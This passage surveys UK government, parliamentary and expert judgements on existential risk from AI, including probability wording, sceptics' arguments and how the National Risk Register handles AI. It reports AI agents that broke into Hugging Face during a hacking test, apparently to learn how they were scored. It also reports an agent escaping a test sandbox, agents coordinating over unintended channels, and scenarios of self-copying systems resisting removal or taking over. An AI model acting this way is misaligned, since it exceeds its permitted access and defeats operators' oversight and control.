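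The wording of *Future risks of frontier AI* may follow the scale at the end of the paper, since several of the scale's phrases appear in the text. For example, the advisers wrote that it was "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years. However, they did not state that they were using the scale.

The evidence against this reading is stronger. The main text uses the phrase "very low likelihood" for the same expert opinion. That phrase is not on the scale and doesn't sound like 10% to 20%, and the office used it again in its longer report of 2024. The sentence also reports the views of outside experts, who may never have seen the scale, and it gives no date.

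The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the other supporting paper, gives an example of an official judgement on the scale. Drawing partly on intelligence assessments, it says generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". Unlike the sentence about existential risk, this one names an event and a date and gives the officials' own view. "Highly unlikely" in the existential risk sentence was therefore probably a loose summary of "very low likelihood", in the everyday sense. In that case the experts may have meant 1%, or one in a million.

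A reader who assumes the scale applies will get a figure perhaps ten times too high, or far more. The office could have prevented this by adding one sentence. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, intelligence analysts should explain any probability wording that is not on the scale. Those rules may not have applied to scientific advisers reporting other people's opinions, but the advisers had printed the scale in their own paper.

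Even strict use of the scale would have hidden the main dispute. Its lowest band runs from just above zero to about 5%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and the AI experts' 3% would both be a "remote chance". The advisers could have expressed their uncertainty better by adding a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, as intelligence analysts do, based on how sound and stable the basis for a judgement is. If the advisers believed there was "a remote chance, with low confidence", that wording would have been more useful to ministers than "insufficient evidence to rule out".

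### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented the papers in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. He said AI would bring a transformation as great as the Industrial Revolution, but also "new dangers and new fears", as reported by the IET, a professional body for engineers. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this and noted that some experts thought it would never happen, but he argued for acting because the consequences would be extremely serious if it did.

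The advisers had described the evidence and the opinions, while Sunak was weighing a low probability against an enormous loss. His argument works even if the probability is quite small, so he didn't need to settle whether "unlikely" meant 1% or 15%. The size of the probability would have mattered more if he had been proposing expensive protection, but he was proposing research and testing and said he would not rush to regulate.

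The summit opened on 1 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and mentioned problems of control among the causes. The declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk, and the word "potential" does not imply any minimum probability. The declaration was important diplomatically because governments that agreed on little else about technology had accepted in writing that catastrophic harm from AI was a proper subject for international cooperation.

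Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute in his speech, and the government launched it at the summit. It was built from a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. Its job was to test advanced models, research safety and share its findings. It was not a regulator and needed companies' agreement to test models before release, but it gave the government a way to gather its own evidence. The advisers had complained in October that people outside the companies couldn't easily find out what new models could do, and that there were no agreed measures of the models' most dangerous abilities.

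### Parliament's judgements

Committees of MPs and peers examine the government's work independently, and their conclusions don't bind ministers. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report on AI in August 2023, before the summit. It listed twelve challenges of governing AI, beginning with bias and privacy and ending with existential risk. The MPs noted that some people considered AI a major threat to human life, and concluded that if this was a possibility, governance had to include protections for national security. They did not try to judge how likely such a threat was.

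They also asked for an AI bill in the next session of Parliament. In its reply that November, the government pointed to the summit and the new institute and declined to rush legislation. In its final report, in May 2024, the committee again treated existential risk as something to monitor and concentrated on present harms. A general election followed within weeks, so a new Labour government had to respond. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

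The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee went further than the MPs or the government's advisers by giving both likelihoods and dates in its February 2024 report on large language models. The peers thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not manifest within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade. They considered fears of existential risk exaggerated and warned ministers not to let those fears distract from more immediate problems. They were more concerned about smaller disasters. They thought an event that killed thousands of people in Britain and did tens of billions in damage was not likely within three years, but they could not rule it out. They also saw no warning signs that would reveal a rapid, uncontrollable growth in AI's abilities before it happened.

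"Almost certain" and "highly likely" are both phrases from the intelligence scale. If the peers meant them in that sense, the chance of an existential catastrophe was at most about 5% within three years and between 10% and 20% within ten. The second figure is close to that of Hubinger of Anthropic, who estimates the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The committee thought such fears were exaggerated, so it can hardly have meant to agree with him. The peers were more likely using "highly likely" as most people do, to mean that they didn't expect a catastrophe in that time. It is also unclear whether a risk "manifests" when the catastrophe occurs or when the danger first becomes real.

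The dates are still an improvement on the advisers' paper, because they allow a partial check. The absence of a catastrophe by February 2027 would be consistent with the first judgement, but also with much more pessimistic ones. The peers' most practical recommendation was that the AI Safety Institute publish an assessment of how engineering advances could lead to catastrophic risk and what the warning signs would be. In its reply that spring, the government pointed to the institute's programme of testing advanced models.

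## The sceptical case and the answers to it

Many academics and engineers share the Lords committee's view that fears of existential risk are exaggerated, though for different reasons. Some object to putting any number on the danger. Others expect AI to lack the abilities it would need to kill or disempower humanity, or expect institutions and physical limits to hold it back. Still others mainly object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

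### Numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on these probabilities. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic that a probability is right.

One way to estimate a risk is to count comparable past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20%. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

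A forecaster could also calculate the risk from an accepted theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, because the main unknowns are technological progress and politics.

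That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a good track record would not settle who is right. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1% and so greatly overstates one-in-a-million dangers. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score. Under another common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion.

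These totals are so large partly because the two people forecast different events, few of which are rare. If both forecast the same events, each with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough, but no forecaster has such a record.

More data on present AI wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a forecast based on the number of deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that forecast would be about today's systems, and people are worried about later ones.

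Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities in principle, but they object to governments using these particular estimates. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't think a forecaster's hunch meets that standard.

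The usual reply is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if the government never states one. Suppose a rule would cost £100 billion and cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of its present value. If the government would pay £1 million to save a life anywhere in the world, it should value eight billion lives at £8,000 trillion. The rule is then worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

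Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this one because the potential loss is so large that almost any guess at the probability would justify the rule. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 30 times the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the reward would be infinite. The calculation also assumes that the rule would work, but they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. That expectation is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, so by their own argument they can't be very confident in it.

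Some sceptics recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. These are easy to defend, but a government that adopted only such policies would in practice be treating the risk as very low, because it would never take measures that only a serious risk could justify.

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus wrote a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends stated probabilities partly because they let people track who forecasts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of progress can be useful, but the two sides disagree about whether being good at them makes someone's extinction forecasts more reliable. The tournament's short-range results have so far shown no link between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they are about AI.

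### What present AI can become

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the dangers of AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity.

LeCun's reasoning rests partly on his view that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is working on "world models" meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict what will happen next. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software, present AI only replays knowledge that people have already built up, according to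 the Korean report *AI ruling humanity is science fiction* (Park, 2026). He also said that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly appear that can dominate humanity.

Doubts about language models were easier to defend in 2025. That year, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* found no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, and pointed to OpenAI's trouble developing GPT-5. Language models have improved enormously since then, and by late 2026 they were completing long software projects and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software therefore covers a great deal, including much of the work of building better AI.

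However, progress has been uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at proofs and programs because each attempt can be checked quickly. Running a company or winning a war gives much slower and less certain feedback. If taking power from humanity is mostly open-ended work, success in mathematics is limited evidence that AI could soon do it.

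LeCun's own plans make his argument less reassuring in the long term. If language models are safe because they don't understand the physical world, then systems that do understand it, which AMI Labs is trying to build, would be more dangerous. If AMI Labs succeeds, his case would rest on his other claim, that people can design AI to be safe.

In Seoul he gave two reasons for believing this: developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) so that they don't give dangerous answers, and developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. But aircraft makers and regulators learned to make flying safe partly by investigating crashes. The people most worried about superintelligence think its first serious failure might leave nobody able to learn from it. The comparison with jets is also a reason to adopt strict standards, and is little reassurance until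 they exist.

The two sides interpret a July 2026 failure very differently. OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

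He is probably right that better isolation would have stopped the break-in. But METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, investigated that August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Probably nobody had asked them to attack another company to do so. Pessimists expect this pattern, in which a system given an ordinary goal pursues it by harmful means that its developers never intended. The incident shows that a leading company used a badly designed sandbox, and so that companies may fail to prevent break-ins even when they could. It doesn't show that a more capable system would escape from a well-designed sandbox.

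Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He doesn't object to people discussing such ideas now and then, but thinks it very harmful when they dominate public debate. He says that many of the worried young employees of AI companies come from philosophy or the humanities and have never done engineering work. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't describe Hinton or Bengio. A person's background is also poor evidence about whether their argument is sound.

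### Institutions and bottlenecks

Some sceptics accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that this would give it much power. They have criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes from one of its two endings, in which a superintelligent system spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone because they are in its way. To do this, the system would need great intelligence, but also mines, machines, transport and workers or robots on a scale that no industry has ever achieved in such a short time.

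Narayanan and Kapoor had made the general case the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They mean that people should not think of AI as a separate species with a will of its own. A new invention has little effect until people build products with it and change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised production around them, which took decades. If AI spreads in a similar way, people will have time to notice and correct problems.

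*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits and that people can control AI systems well enough without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that safety concerns might delay the use of AI for decades in some areas. That is plausible for hospitals, where regulators and insurers have a say, but less plausible for a software company whose competitors already use AI agents.

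The argument from slow adoption also applies better to AI's benefits than to its harms. A hospital has to choose to use a new system, but a cyberattack does not require the victim's agreement, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them first. A hostile system would still face physical limits, since it would need equipment, energy and materials, but it would not have to follow the rules that slow down a hospital.

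In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered a critic who accepted that AI's economic effects so far looked like those of a normal technology, but argued that its dangers did not. He pointed to cyberattacks, biological threats and the way AI models acquire abilities that nobody planned, and thought these justified extraordinary government powers, including limits on what companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor set out the disadvantages of such powers and argue for resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

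*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, followed that November. The title refers to a chart with two scales: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. Kapoor and colleagues say that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only AI's power seriously, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. In the opposite corner are people who take only the bottlenecks seriously. They treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues say that too few people take both seriously.

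Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Sceptics often stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe. This makes their view less reassuring than it first seems, because if people work hard to remove bottlenecks to get the benefits of AI sooner, those bottlenecks will offer less protection against its dangers.

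They also call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. This is not a reversal, because the 2025 definition of "normal" already included transformative technologies. But their new research organisation, STABL, plans to look for early warnings of recursive self-improvement, which suggests they think it could matter. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

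Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as only one of many defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to cope when some models do harm. This is a strong answer to misuse, because better protection against disease or hacking helps no matter who is attacking. It addresses misaligned superintelligence less well, since the defenders would probably rely on AI systems too, and those might also be misaligned.

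### Whether AI could kill everyone

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he says most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis, and he calls for one. Scientists at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, later attempted part of such an analysis.

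Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They assumed that an AI system was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Killing most of humanity did not count as success.

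They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and found that it would be very hard to cause human extinction by any of them. Even if an AI system fired every nuclear weapon in the world, some people would probably survive. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move to cooler places. But they could not rule out extinction from an engineered disease or from deliberate, far more extreme heating of the planet. The main obstacle to extinction by disease would be communities that cut themselves off. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover.

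Vermeer argues that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. It would fail if it didn't meet all four conditions. He still thinks it plausible that someone could create a system that meets them, perhaps unintentionally.

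Vermeer's first requirement is the most questionable. People have driven many animals to extinction without intending to, by hunting them or taking over their habitat. AI systems that controlled the world's industry for centuries might do the same to humans while pursuing some other goal. The RAND team studied particular kinds of disaster, so their findings are of little use in judging the risk of such a slow displacement. They also excluded disempowerment that people survive.

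In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he doubts that they will try to take over any time soon. Even if they did, he says, someone would still have to explain how they could kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone do this well. RAND's findings support his view that killing everyone would be very difficult. But they also weaken his case, because RAND's team started with similar doubts and found two ways it could happen that they couldn't rule out.

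Pessimists often reply that they don't need to describe the method an AI would use. A beginner who plays chess against a world champion can't predict the champion's moves but can be fairly sure who will win. The comparison works only if superior skill is enough, and even a perfect player can't win with only a king. The dispute is therefore partly about what resources an AI system would start with, which depends on how much control over factories, laboratories and weapons people have already given to AI.

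### Attention to present harms

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial called on people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) notes that the editors thought frightening stories about extinction got in the way of serious discussion of actual risks. Also in 2023, Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argued for focusing on the real harm AI does instead of what they called end-of-humanity hype. The harms that concern such critics include biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Some add that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from their conduct. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that vague claims about extinction were a "smokescreen".

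Whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms does not depend on how likely extinction is. The question is how people divide their attention, which is easier to test than the danger itself. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

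Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI might do. In the third experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

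Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. One result from the second experiment supports the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

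The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But participants could rate both kinds of danger highly without choosing between them, while a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether talk of extinction affects how such institutions use them. They also measured opinions just after a single reading, not after months of news coverage.

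Warning about extinction may not even be an effective way to get attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. If that result is typical, talking about extinction weakens campaigners' own cause more than it draws attention away from others.

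Both studies predate a viral post from September 2026, in which Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people at these companies believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soon afterwards, Jordan told Cerf that doubters had long expected this "hysteria". An experiment using headlines can't measure how such intense coverage affects the rest of the debate.

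Worries about AI can also reinforce one another. Someone who fears losing control of AI and someone who objects to biased hiring software may both want independent testing and more openness from companies. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is usually so. Ignoring advanced AI can have its own drawbacks. According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), much of the political left has refused to engage seriously with the technology and left the debate to the right.

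Sceptics disagree about whether fear of AI benefits AI companies. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI could kill everyone. LeCun told Forlini that such warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Neither offers a way to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which have also attracted investors. Marcus also thinks many people at these companies sincerely believe the warnings, so the warnings could help the companies without being a marketing ploy.

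### Improbable or unknowable

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by the future they expect and places most sceptics in the "replacement doctrine". They expect AI to take over much of people's work, but not to cause extinction or let one country defeat all the others. This group includes optimists and people who fear mass unemployment.

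LeCun and Marcus fit this description fairly well. So does the psychologist Steven Pinker, who questioned AI doomsday scenarios in a 2018 book. In his 2026 essay, Pinker contrasts his view with that of Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. All three sceptics are making a forecast when they call extinction improbable, even if they don't give a number, and events could count against it. LeCun, for example, would have reason to reconsider if an AI system broke out of a well-designed sandbox, or if one system suddenly improved in many fields at once.

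Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify by what they expect, because they argued in 2024 that nobody has good grounds for a probability. If they are right, this applies to low estimates as well as high ones. There is no reference class for superintelligence arriving safely either, so LeCun's complete lack of concern has no better basis than Alexander's one in three.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't always keep to this position. They suspect that published estimates are too high, and say that anyone who wants to use one should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. When Lina Khan, then head of the American consumer protection agency, described her 15% estimate as optimistic, they answered that it was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. They were not offering this as a forecast, but it shows how hard it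 is to discuss the danger without some rough idea of its size.

The two kinds of scepticism can lead to different policies. A government that is confident the danger is tiny has little reason to spend money watching for it, but one that thinks the probability is unknowable has good reason to pay for tests and early warnings, as Kapoor and colleagues now want. The British government's scientific advisers included both views in their 2023 paper.

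## How Britain's risk registers record the danger

The government's scientific advisers gave no probability for an AI catastrophe in 2023, but officials do estimate probabilities for most of the other disasters they plan for. They publish many of these estimates in the National Risk Register. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. Most of its 95 entries have separate scores for likelihood and impact, but AI has neither score.

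### How officials score a risk

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill.

They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* gives the same periods for the 2023 edition. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services.

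| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The highest score on the impact scale is 5, for events with large numbers of deaths and injuries and high economic costs. A pandemic, a national power outage and a major loss of drinking water all score 5, so human extinction could not score higher than these events.

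Officials include a total failure of the electricity network even though they call it "highly unlikely", so the rule against highly unlikely extremes does not necessarily exclude extinction by AI. The kind of evidence available may matter more. Under older internal guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials were supposed to base each worst case on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. For a national blackout, they can study the power failures that spread across Spain and Portugal in 2025, but they have nothing comparable for extinction by AI.

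### AI in the registers since 2023

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, Tech Monitor reported. Officials listed it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running challenge rather than a sudden emergency, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. They did not assess any of these because, they said, chronic risks needed "a separate process", which they were setting up. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* called it a shame that the new edition did not update such serious risks.

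The 2025 register again treated AI as a chronic risk, and this time the separate process had produced a companion volume, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it, and it came out that July. It covers 26 risks but contains no probabilities. Officials argued that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective. Instead, they reviewed the literature, described possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

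The four pages on AI concentrate on the most capable models, but don't mention loss of control. They cover biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and job losses, and note that someone might use AI to design a biological weapon. The nearest they come to loss of control is a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The two long-term uncertainties they discuss are employment and an AI arms race between countries.

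This omission is surprising because the Government Office for Science had described the possible routes to an existential threat less than two years earlier. The chapter cites that 2023 paper, but only for examples of what AI systems can do, such as passing exams.

The analysis also advises organisations running their own workshops about the future to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", since the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. This is sensible advice for most of the 26 risks, but less helpful for deciding whether an extreme outcome is possible. However, the analysis also suggests starting with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable.

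The 2026 register added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026). They include a cyber attack on water infrastructure, interference in democracy and a failure of digital systems like the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. None of the seven is a scenario in which humans lose control of AI. The register describes AI as something that makes other emergencies worse, for example by automating cyber attacks so that they are faster and need less skill. The guide still lists the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk.

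### The science department's own register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February but did not say whether it would. He said that the 2025 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis already covered AI, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI Risk Register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

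Most of what the public knows about the AI Risk Register comes from answers like this one. The Central AI Risk Function, a team the department set up in autumn 2023, keeps the register, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. The minister Saqib Bhatti explained in February 2024 that the team also finds an owner for each risk elsewhere in government.

The Conservative government had promised to publish the register, starting in spring 2024. When an MP asked how many risks were on it, the department repeated this promise but gave no number, according to Parallel Parliament. Labour won the election that summer, and in December Lord Vallance, a minister in the new government, said it was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. Neither he nor Jarvis mentioned a published version, so the government appears never to have released one. In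 these answers, ministers did not disclose what the loss-of-control scenarios are, how likely officials think they are, or what the government would do if one happened.

It also isn't clear what officials mean by loss of control. On the day Mohamed's question was submitted, the science department was also asked how it defined the term and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described the AISI's research in reply but gave no definition. RAND had recommended a shared definition the previous July, in a report on loss-of-control emergencies that the government had commissioned, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. If departments don't share a definition, they could disagree about the probability and not notice that they are assessing different events.

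### Where the published estimates would fall

The published estimates of extinction or disempowerment cover periods from ten years to a century, so they have to be converted to five-year risks before they can be compared with the register's bands. The simplest way is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the chance of catastrophe over 100 years is 5%, the chance of avoiding it is 95%. Five years is a twentieth of a century, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe for five years is the twentieth root of 0.95, or about 0.9974, which leaves a risk of about 0.26%. In general, a probability p over T years becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(5/T) over five years.

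The table applies this to the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Hubinger said "above 10%", so his row shows a minimum.

| Estimate | Over five years | Likelihood score | Over two years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% over 10 years | 5.1% | 4 | 2.1% | 3 |
| AI researchers: 5% over 100 years | 0.26% | 2 | 0.10% | 1 |
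| AI experts: 3% over 78 years | 0.20% (just under) | 1 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% over 78 years | 0.02% | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |

On Hubinger's estimate, extinction by AI would score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same as the next pandemic, which officials count among the most significant risks Britain faces. The researchers' estimate would fall near the bottom of the second likelihood band. The estimates from the tournament's experts and superforecasters would both fall in the lowest band, even though the experts' figure is eight times the superforecasters'.

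The likelihood rating also depends on whether officials assess the risk over two years or five. Using AI to spread a disease is clearly malicious, so officials would assess it over two years. A misaligned system is harder to classify, because no person intends the harm but the system may still work against anyone who tries to stop it. Officials use the shorter period for malicious threats because they change quickly, as does AI. But using two years instead of five would by itself move the researchers' estimate down a band.

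The larger problem is the assumption that the risk is constant, which the tournament's participants clearly didn't share. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were spread evenly up to 2100, about 0.04% would fall before 2030. Their median forecast for 2030 was 0.0001%, nearly 400 times lower. An even spread would give the AI experts 0.31% by 2030, about 16 times their actual forecast of 0.02%. Both groups thought the danger would come mostly from systems that nobody had built yet.

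Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 5% and expects all the danger to fall in the ten years after the first superintelligence. Her five-year estimate is close to zero while superintelligence is a long way off. Once it arrives, her estimate for the next five years is about 2.5%, which scores 3 for likelihood. Her five-year estimate has risen by two bands, although her estimate for the century hasn't changed.

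A five-year assessment could therefore show almost no risk until the danger was close. That matters less for floods, because planners can improve defences after each one. An international agreement on AI might take longer than five years to negotiate, and governments would need it before anyone built the first superintelligence.

### Treating AI as a chronic risk

The chronic category does suit one part of the danger, gradual disempowerment. The guide defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that "gradually erode the economy, security, or way of life". It also spares officials from choosing a single likelihood score when informed estimates range from 1 to 4. Whenever the government updates the register, the officials responsible for each emergency have to show how AI and other chronic risks could make that emergency worse.

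The disadvantage is that AI has no emergency scenario of its own in the public register. An acute entry describes a particular event, with estimates of how likely it is and how bad it would be. Local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health services, can then plan for it. If an AI system copied itself across thousands of computers and resisted removal, that would be a sudden event needing an emergency response, but the forums have no official scenario for it.

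Officials could list AI as both a chronic and an acute risk, as they already do with terrorism, cyber threats and animal disease. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers changes in these threats, while the National Risk Register has acute entries for terrorist attacks, cyber attacks and outbreaks.

In defence, Jarvis said that the government keeps the register under review so that it contains the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, and that it assesses AI elsewhere. The guide argues more generally that the register only needs a representative range of risks, because many emergencies have the same consequences, such as power cuts or crowded hospitals, and the country can prepare for those whatever the cause.

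General emergency plans work well for some of the harm AI could do. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or an AI system has cut off its electricity. But a plan for power cuts doesn't settle who can order a data centre to shut down, or how to remove a system that keeps moving. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. According to ControlAI, the campaign group that advised on it, the amendment would let the government order British data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency.

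An emergency plan for extinction would be of little use because nobody would be left to carry it out, so the government can only try to prevent it. An acute entry would be most useful for a smaller loss of control that people could still contain, and the evidence for such a scenario grew stronger in 2026. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant them to have.

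Narayan said that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. He also warned that AI advancing faster than the means of controlling it could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security". By then the government was paying for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, although its public register still didn't describe such an emergency. The classified assessment behind the register may describe one, because the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

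### The campaign to call superintelligence a security threat

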